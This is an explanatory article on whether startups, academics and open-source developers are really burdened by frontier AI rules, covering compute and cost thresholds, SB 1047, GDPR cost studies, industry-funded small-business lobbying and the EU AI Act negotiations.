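# Startups, academics and open-source developers as the cited victims of frontier AI rules

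## What frontier AI rules cover and how size thresholds work

Frontier AI rules are laws and bills that impose safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They typically require a developer to write and follow a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Legislators in the European Union, several American states and the US Congress have proposed or passed such rules since 2023. Opponents have often objected on behalf of startups, academics and open-source hobbyists (together, "small actors"), even though most of the rules apply only above a size threshold that few small actors come near.

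In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that one such bill, California's SB 1047, would "cripple public sector and academic AI research" (Li, 2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*). She conceded later in the article that academic AI models "fall beneath this threshold" today, but predicted that if governments put more money into public-sector AI, universities would train larger models that the bill would cover. Assessing that forecast requires knowing what the thresholds count and what burdens come with crossing one.

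### Compute, cost and revenue

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more regulatory scrutiny. In frontier AI rules, the quantity has usually been computation, training cost or company revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Li was one of its three leaders.

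A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach the order's threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, poses "systemic risk". According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded the American one.

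Computation is a practical measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler add that computation costs money, so a high enough threshold covers only the best-resourced developers and leaves out startups and academics. Sparing small actors was part of the case for compute thresholds from early on.

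The computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. None of these links is firm, and Heim and Koessler call the result a "very crude proxy". A compute threshold can cover a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. It also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training. Developers can also make up for less training by using more computation when the model runs, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more can usually replace about 99% of the computation in training. For these reasons Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, and the safeguards a developer must adopt to be based on tests of the model itself.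 Bommasani and colleagues largely agree.

A cost threshold is based on how much a developer spends on training. The final text of SB 1047 combined one with a compute threshold. A newly trained model was a "covered model", whose developer had duties under the bill, only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Fortune (2024), reporting the veto, described the bill's scope by the cost threshold alone.

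A cost threshold is easy for a startup to understand but harder for a regulator to audit. Two developers can spend different amounts on the same training run if one pays list price for rented chips while the other gets a bulk discount or owns the hardware. Someone also has to decide whether to count salaries and failed trial runs. Bommasani and colleagues list monetary cost among the measures that are difficult to calibrate across developers. A cost threshold also misses any dangerous model that is cheap to train.

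A revenue threshold determines which rules apply based on the size of the company rather than the properties of its model. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall outside one of the tests that trigger record-keeping duties. California and New York legislators took up revenue thresholds for frontier AI in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues accept that a threshold based on revenue or headcount may be the right tool for sheltering new companies, but they judge generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models while small by conventional measures. They also worry that a revenue threshold could cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

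That second worry mostly disappears if the law covers only companies that exceed both a revenue threshold and a computation threshold, since a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot does not train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The DeepSeek problem remains, as does a related one. A laboratory with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could pay for a very large training run and still fall below the revenue threshold.

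### Models made from other models

Few small actors train a large model from scratch. Most start from someone else's, often an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. A common modification is fine-tuning, or further training on additional data to change how the model behaves, for instance to make it better at mathematics or following instructions. A derivative model is a copy of an existing model, whether unmodified, fine-tuned or combined with other software.

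These practices complicate any threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and releases the weights, and a graduate student fine-tunes a copy on a single rented machine. The student's model is above the threshold if the law adds the original training to the fine-tuning, but far below it if only the fine-tuning counts. The final text of SB 1047 addressed this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A modified copy of a covered model became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that amount of computation, it remained a derivative of the original.

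Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training, and that the highest share they found for a large model was about 14%. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, one thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning.

Experts disagree about whether to count fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because people fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version would burden each of them and greatly increase the number of regulated parties. A recital of the EU AI Act counts all the computation that goes into a model before deployment, including fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American rules count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, which is roughly where they find a measurable gain in general performance.

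Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a harder problem because the new model inherits some of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to a factor of ten from distillation and similar techniques, so that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might count as if it had taken 10^26. This would close a loophole for large developers, but it would also bring small developers closer to the threshold and make it harder for them to tell in advance whether they exceed it. An early draft of SB 1047 had the same problem because it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A developer can add up its own computation, but predicting how its model will compare with the best of a given year is much less certain,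 which gave startups without lawyers reason to dislike the clause.

### What it costs to cross a compute threshold

The cost of a computation is its total FLOP divided by the number of FLOP a chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent.

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a cautious estimate of their actual speed is 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

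The GPU rental price is less certain. A round figure of $2 an hour was reasonable for 2024 and 2025 but is now too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

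| Training computation | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 6.9 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP (fine-tuning line, SB 1047) | 21 million | $42 million | $61 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 1047, Executive Order 14110) | 69 million | $139 million | $205 million |

These estimates have wide margins. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called rather optimistic, and their total implies a speed of about 7 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. At that speed and the November 2026 rent, the same computation would cost $115 million. Neither method includes staff or experiments before the final run, so the full cost is higher.

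The price of a fixed amount of computation falls over the long run. Heim and Koessler cite a study in which the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, a price drop of about 28% a year. If that trend held from today, the $205 million run would cost $100 million in a little over two years and about $39 million in five.

Computing prices have risen lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Carmen Li, the founder of the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people in 2025 had expected the price of computation to "keep going down forever". Instead, on-demand rents for several generations of chip rose by 15 to 20% in early 2026. Switching to newer hardware may not save money either.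 Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it is cheaper for a developer only if it does more than 3.2 times the work of an H100. Crossing a compute threshold therefore gets cheaper over a decade, but not in every year.

By contrast, a $100 million cost threshold always takes $100 million to cross, but cheaper hardware lets developers do more computation before reaching it. At November 2026 chip rental prices and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. After two more doublings in computation per dollar, it would buy 2 × 10^26. Under a rule like SB 1047, which required a model to pass both thresholds, the compute threshold is harder to reach at today's prices, but the dollar threshold would become harder once 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million. By Heim and Koessler's lower cost estimate, the dollar threshold was already harder to reach in 2024.

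Such a dollar floor helps small actors a good deal. Under the bill's final text, Li's forecast about universities would come true only if a university spent more than $100 million training a single model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model with an amount of computation that now costs about $60 million. Public funding could conceivably reach that scale, but hardware progress alone would never bring a university over the $100 million line. The EU AI Act's threshold has no dollar floor. Reaching it costs about $20 million now and, on the long-run trend, would cost around $4 million in five years, within reach of many startups, unless the European Commission uses its power to amend the threshold. The drawback of a dollar floor for safety is that the models it exempts become more capable as computation gets cheaper.

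### Direct duties, indirect effects and four questions

A threshold determines who has a direct duty, meaning an obligation that the law itself places on a person or firm, but a rule can also harm people who have no such duty. For example, a company above the threshold might stop releasing its model's weights because of the legal risk, or release them under a stricter licence. Researchers who used to download those weights would then lose access or face tighter terms, even though the law doesn't mention them. This is an indirect effect, meaning harm to an exempt party that occurs because a regulated developer changes what it releases or on what terms.

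In much of the argument over frontier AI rules, one side talks about direct duties and the other about indirect effects. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply to Li, Marcus objected that she had not made clear how far SB 1047's requirements depended on the scale of training. This is a stronger objection to the suggestion that students would have to file safety plans than to Li's worry that they would lose access to open models. Whether that worry was justified depends on what the large developers would have done.

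Four questions help to separate a sound complaint from a weak one.

1. What did the text contain on the day of the claim? Bills change quickly. SB 1047 had the clause about comparable performance in May 2024 and lacked it in the final version, so the same complaint could be fair in spring and out of date by the end of summer.
2. Who had a direct duty? The answer depends on the thresholds and also on the treatment of derivative models, since a high line for new models gives little comfort to a hobbyist if a separate clause covers fine-tuned copies.
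3. Was an indirect effect plausible? A critic should be able to name a regulated developer with a reason to withdraw or restrict something, and small actors who depend on it and have no good substitute.
4. Who made the claim, and who stood to gain? Li was a professor and also the founder of World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune. An interest of that kind does not make an argument wrong, and founders know things about startups that legislators do not. The question matters most when a company well above the threshold, or an investor in one, opposes a bill in the name of people whom the bill exempts.

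## Small firms in earlier fights over regulation, and what compliance cost them

Long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier AI, large companies and wealthy families argued on behalf of small businesses in fights over taxes, app stores and online privacy. They built their case on the true premise that complying with a rule usually costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one.

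Compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue because part of the cost is fixed. Suppose a rule costs every firm a fixed amount F a year, plus an amount v for each euro of revenue. A firm with revenue R then spends a share F/R + v of its revenue on compliance. F/R shrinks as the firm grows, while v stays the same. If F is €80,000, roughly the cost of one specialist, it takes 8% of revenue at a firm that earns €1 million and 0.008% at one that earns €1 billion.

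### What the GDPR cost

Economists have studied this effect most closely in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Firms that handle EU residents' personal data must keep records of what they do with it, secure it, report breaches, and correct or delete it on request. Some must also appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is larger.

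Unlike most frontier AI rules, the GDPR has no general exemption by size, as the economist Jiménez Hernández noted in a presentation published by the US Federal Trade Commission. It has a narrow exception for companies with fewer than 250 employees, which don't have to keep records of their data processing unless the processing is risky, according to The National Law Review. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend this exception to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees that also meet a turnover or asset limit, Agence Europe reported, though the GDPR's other duties still apply to them.

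The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's effect comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and within a year that number fell by almost a million, or about 32%. The rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Of the 650 German app developers they also surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. They attribute the declines to fixed costs. An existing app with few users isn't worth the expense of compliance, and a developer won't start a new one unless the expected revenue covers the higher cost.

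Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, reply that the study mostly measured Google's own removals. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps. The number of apps then fell by more than 116,000 in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect, which looks more like a removal by Google than thousands of developers separately deciding to leave. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters that followed.

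This is a serious objection to the figure for apps that left. It weakens the figure for new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals fell by about half on Apple's store too. But the GDPR covers any app with EU users, wherever its developer is based, so the study had almost no unaffected apps for comparison and could not clearly separate the GDPR's effect from that of another cause common to both stores. The study also counts apps without sorting developers by size, so it suggests that marginal products are sensitive to compliance costs but does not show that small firms lost ground to large ones.

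Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding deals for EU technology firms with deals elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports their main result, that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR. For ventures up to three years old, the relative fall was 30.3%. They found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so a boom confined to the United States is unlikely to explain the difference.

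However, the data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six months. A relative fall also overstates Europe's loss if investors moved deals from Europe to the comparison countries, because each moved deal lowers Europe's total and raises theirs. The shift in foreign money seems to have been real. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that US investors also played a smaller role as lead or sole backers of European ventures.

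Neither study measures what compliance cost firms of different sizes. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR, the EU firms stored about 26% less data than the American firms. From such changes, they infer that the law raised the cost of data by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest fifth. Data is a small part of these firms' costs, so total variable production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, which should hurt small firms most.

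Company accounts provide weaker evidence of the same effect. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) examined about 277,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU. Among technology firms, those most exposed to European consumers had 2.1% lower profits after the GDPR took effect, with no fall in sales, and the effect faded from 2019. Small firms fared worse than large ones when size was measured by staff or assets, but not when it was measured by sales. Frey and Presidente urge caution about this comparison because their database over-represents large companies.

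An earlier working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported much larger losses, 8% of profits and 2% of sales, across all exposed firms. In the published study, the average effect across all industries was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Amazon (2025) still repeated the working paper's figures, via a research review from Bocconi University, in an article that called for changes to the GDPR and stressed the costs to small companies.

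All of this evidence concerns a law that applied to almost every firm with European customers. It supports startups' objections to rules they must follow much more than it supports objections made on their behalf to a rule that applies only once training costs reach $100 million.

### Small-business groups with large backers

In July 2020, shortly before the chief executives of four large online platforms were due to testify to a House antitrust subcommittee, the Connected Commerce Council (2020) wrote to the subcommittee's leaders on behalf of "more than 10,000 small business members". Amazon and Google funded the council. Two years later, when the council was opposing bills to restrain the largest platforms, Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* reported that 61 of 70 businesses contacted from the council's directory of roughly 5,000 said they were not members,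 and many did not recognise its name. The council had by then taken the directory off its website.

Its president, Jake Ward, had already denied that it was a front. He told The Washington Post that 3C represented thousands of small businesses and said, "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech." The newspaper found a member who held views of his own but had not known of Google's relationship with the group. The Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries* reports that Ward also ran a second non-profit, Data Catalyst, with money from Google and Facebook. Oracle, a rival of Google, acknowledged paying for the watchdog's own earlier work on Google, according to Fortune (2016).

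The Connected Commerce Council argued that small firms would be affected indirectly. In June 2022 it publicised a survey in which small businesses opposed stopping platforms from offering integrated tools that save them time and money. Many shops may well hold this view, since a business that depends on cheap online advertising has reason to worry about a law that might make the advertising worse. But legislators would weigh the claim differently if they knew that the company selling the advertising had helped pay for it.

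In 2025 California legislators considered AB 566, a bill to make browser makers, including Google, offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Google took no public position, but The Markup (2025) found that it had emailed small businesses, warning that the bill would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers" and asking them to sign a petition. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council (3C), not Google's. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, learned of the email campaign from a reporter.

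ACT, The App Association, presents itself as the voice of small app developers. It opposed the Open App Markets Act, a federal bill that would have forced Apple and Google to allow competing app stores on their phones. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding. The association acknowledged this but maintains that it speaks for its developer members. Developers were on both sides of the fight. The Coalition for App Fairness, which Epic Games and Spotify helped found, campaigned for the bill.

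Some ties of this kind are weak evidence. The Intercept (2018) reported that all three founders of Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, had worked at Google, and that a Google employee had promoted its launch. Engine replied that the employee had helped it get started but never held a formal role. Who provides most of a group's budget is a much better guide to who sets its positions than where its founders used to work.

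### Family farms and the estate tax

Supporters of repealing the US estate tax also pointed to small enterprises, arguing that the tax forced grieving families to sell their farms. In April 2001 David Cay Johnston reported in the New York Times that the American Farm Bureau Federation, a leading advocate of repeal, could not cite a single farm lost to the tax. Neil Harl, an Iowa State University economist who advised farmers on their taxes, had looked for such a case and never found one.

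The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2005 that only 65 farm estates would have owed the estate tax in 2000 if the exemption had been $3.5 million, and that 13 of those might have lacked the liquid assets to pay it. Farm groups reply that counting lost farms leaves out the families who bought life insurance, paid for estate planning or sold land early to avoid losing theirs. Those costs are real, but they are much smaller than the loss of a farm, and a higher exemption removes most of them.

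### Why legislators listen

Gallup's surveys regularly find that about two thirds of Americans have high confidence in small business, while fewer than one in five feel that way about big business. Every legislator also has small firms in the district whose owners vote there. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required federal agencies to consider how their rules affect small entities, which gives the complaint that a rule burdens small firms a formal place in rule-making.

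Support from a group that seems independent can also add weight to a company's argument. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied the comments that companies and non-profits sent to US agencies about proposed rules. Non-profits were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after receiving a grant from the company's foundation, and their comments resembled the company's more closely. When a company's grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to what the company had written. The grantees were charities rather than trade associations, and the correlation cannot prove that the grants changed any rule, but it is consistent with officials giving a point more credit when they hear it from several apparently separate sources. In the Washington Examiner's *Smaller tech firms advocate bipartisan antitrust bills by bashing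 Big Tech*, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said the aim of enlisting such allies is to give lawmakers "cover" for a vote their constituents would dislike.

### The exemption test

One way to test whether an opponent's concern for small firms is genuine is to exempt those firms and see whether the opponent drops the objection. This is more direct than examining funding records, which cannot settle the question.

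In July 2000, Senate Democrats proposed larger estate tax exemptions for family farms and businesses as an alternative to repeal. Supporters of repeal voted this down and passed full repeal, which President Clinton vetoed. The exemption has since risen from $675,000 a person to $15 million, far above the value of most family farms. The campaign for repeal goes on, but concern for the typical farm cannot be the main reason.

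The test is fair only if the exemption would remove the harm that the opponent described. The antitrust bills of 2022 applied only to a handful of the largest platforms, so small sellers were exempt from the start, but this did not address 3C's stated worry about losing useful tools. A clause protecting those tools would have been a fair test. Easier certification for small companies would meet one of Amazon's requests on the GDPR, but Amazon also wants the law as a whole reformed and enforced more uniformly, which no small-firm exemption would achieve.

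A firm just below a threshold may also reasonably object to the rules it would face if it grew. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A startup that expects to cross a threshold soon can therefore keep objecting in good faith after it wins an exemption, though it is then objecting to the duties of a larger company. An opponent may also dislike a bill for quite different reasons, and the honest course is then to argue those without citing small firms.

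Most frontier AI bills included a size threshold from the first draft, which makes the claim that they hurt small firms unusually easy to test. Opponents who still argued that a bill would hurt startups, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did against SB 1047, needed to show how it would do so despite the exemption.

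## European startups and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The first major fight over frontier AI rules was about the EU AI Act. Two of the startups at the centre of that fight, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, trained general-purpose models themselves, so the draft they opposed would have imposed duties on them directly.

### The Parliament's draft of June 2023

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. It banned some uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, fitted this scheme badly because the model behind it had no single use. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore adopted a position with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

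*Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, sets out the main duties. Developers would have had to show the authorities how they handled foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* also lists checks of training data for bias and describes the duties as a whole as "basically a duty of due diligence".

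The Parliament's June 2023 text defined foundation models without a compute, cost or revenue threshold, and its Article 28b covered open-source models too. A startup with twenty employees would have had the same duties as Google. Much of the work, such as documenting training data and assessing risks, is a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most, so European startups that trained their own models had a fair complaint about this text.

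Large developers would also have had to change their practices. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that foundation model providers largely failed to meet the proposed requirements and rarely disclosed enough about their data and computation.

### Startups with access to ministers

That summer, 150 European companies signed an open letter against the Parliament's text. They warned that firms developing or using foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". The letter's three initiators were René Obermann, who chairs the board of the aerospace group Airbus, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia, and Cédric O, a former French minister.

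As France's secretary of state for digital transition, Cédric O told a New York conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. By the summer of 2023 he was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and ran its relations with the EU. He wrote then that the foundation-model provisions would in effect prohibit European language models. This was an exaggeration, because Article 28b set conditions for selling models but did not ban any.

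Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) followed the two startups' lobbying in a second report, *Trojan horses*. According to the report, France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

Mistral was founded in April 2023, raised €105 million within about four weeks and had 22 employees. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after its founding. Representatives of Mistral and another French startup, Dust, also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that it was the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the top of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

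In Germany, between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz and the ministers for economic and digital affairs. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire cabinet at a government retreat that August. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models. Microsoft had made much the same argument to the Commission in March.

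### An exemption that did not end the opposition

In October 2023 the negotiators turned to a tiered scheme that would have required outside audits and a risk-mitigation strategy only from providers of "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. All other developers would have had lighter duties, mainly on copyright.

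This was close to the exemption a defender of startups might have asked for. In a position paper of 13 October, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models only. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier.

France, Germany and Italy went further than Microsoft. Their refusal to accept binding rules for foundation models halted the talks on 10 November, and they later proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis (2023) objected in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed such codes, and that they would face no penalty for breaking them.

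Mistral could oppose even the tiered text in good faith, because it intended to build much larger models and the lighter duties would still have applied to its existing ones. But reducing Mistral's burden did not require letting OpenAI and Google regulate themselves. To justify their position, the three governments had to rely on the separate principle that the law should regulate uses rather than models, and the difficulties of a company with 22 employees do not support that principle.

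Small firms also had reasons to favour rules for model developers. Bareis argued that the three governments' proposal would move compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to the thousands of small businesses and public agencies that adapt and deploy their models. A startup that builds a medical tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool, and it can meet that responsibility more cheaply if the model's developer has tested the model and documented the results. Bareis wrote that "all" the costs would move, which is too strong, because the rules on high-risk uses would have applied to the startup in any case. Still, Europe had far more startups building on models than training them, and the 150-company letter did not distinguish between the two groups' interests.

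### Light duties for most models, heavier ones above 10^25 FLOP

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The Act now calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and sorts them into two tiers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under a genuinely free licence, publishes its weights and charges nothing for it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary.

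The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt its provider from any of the obligations.

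According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in early 2024. Within a year, about 20 systems were above it, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The threshold therefore did not cover Europe's startups when negotiators set it, but it would soon cover those that kept up with the frontier.

The lower tier covers much smaller models. Commission guidelines treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 FLOP, which costs only about $200,000 at late-2026 compute rental prices. Many startups can afford that, so the Act can apply to small developers too. However, their duties are mostly paperwork and apply only to models supplied commercially.

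Both startups were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine".

### Microsoft's €15 million

On 26 February 2024 Microsoft announced an agreement to offer Mistral's models on its Azure cloud and a €15 million investment that would convert into shares at the startup's next funding round. Several members of the European Parliament concluded that they had been misled. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green who had worked on the Act, said the story of European champions "seems to have been a front" for an American-influenced lobby, as RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny* reported. Her colleague Alexandra Geese called for an investigation. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act, described Mistral's lobbying as "legitimate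 but strong".

Mensch replied that Mistral remained an independent European company and that its reselling agreement was one of several such partnerships. Coulter (2024), in *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*, reported that a French finance ministry official denied that the government had known of the deal during the negotiations. A ministry spokesperson told Euronews Next that France had not favoured Mistral in the talks and that Microsoft's investment was small.

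Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral in 2024 was small. Mistral had raised seven times as much in its first month, and €15 million would buy roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company at the €5.8 billion valuation it reached later that year. Access to Azure's customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the cash. Fortune (2024) reported that Britain's competition regulator looked into the partnership and closed the case in May. The regulator was concerned with market power, not lobbying.

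The timing gave the critics a better argument. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, inferred that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. The Microsoft announcement came about eleven weeks after the December deal on the Act, so talks lasting three months would have begun shortly before that deal, and longer talks would have overlapped with the autumn campaign. People involved in the Act also told Bertuzzi that Microsoft and Google lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

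None of this shows that Microsoft directed or paid for Mistral's campaign. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the Parliament's draft, which would have bound it from the day it released a model. It also argued under its own name. The Connected Commerce Council, by contrast, had sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament on behalf of small firms during an earlier fight over platform rules. Most of the signatories did not remember signing when journalists contacted them, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report on technology lobbying by the Dutch research group SOMO. The council told SOMO that it publicly disclosed its partnership with Google.

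Microsoft's stated position also differed from the French government's. Microsoft had accepted duties for the most capable models, which would have covered those of its partner OpenAI, whereas the French, German and Italian proposal would have left such models to self-regulation. Microsoft stood to gain from that proposal, but a shared interest does not amount to the arrangement van Sparrentak alleged.

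Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, made a narrower criticism that holds up better. He told Euronews Next that Mistral had warned it would be forced to partner with Microsoft or a similar company without concessions. "Now they got all their wishes, and they do it anyway," he said. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group critical of monopolies, attributed European developers' reliance on American companies less to regulation than to the cost of computing power and Europe's shortage of venture capital, neither of which depended on Article 28b.

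### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most European startups fine-tuned other companies' models and worried instead about whether this made them providers. The Act as adopted in 2024 did not specify when it did. A recital stated only that developers may modify or fine-tune a model "into new models", so for more than a year a startup could reasonably complain that it did not know whether it had duties.

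The European Commission (2025) settled most of this in guidelines that July. Someone who modifies another firm's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $20 million. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the original computation, in this case 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. Even at 14%, the highest share Heim and Koessler found for a large model, it would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold today.

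The 15% line that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for American rules would fall at 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in this example. Their line determines when fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute, while the Commission's determines who becomes responsible for the modified model. A startup that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed their line but have no provider duties under the Commission's.

A startup that crosses the one-third line when modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the startup takes on the full duties of the upper tier.

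A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took. If it also cannot estimate the figure from the number of parameters and training examples, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For an original without systemic risk, the substitute is one third of 10^23 FLOP. If such a model actually took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the usual threshold would be 3 × 10^24. The substitute is 90 times lower, and a startup could reach it for under $100,000. A small firm could therefore acquire duties, though only the light ones, just because a larger firm had not disclosed how much computation it used.

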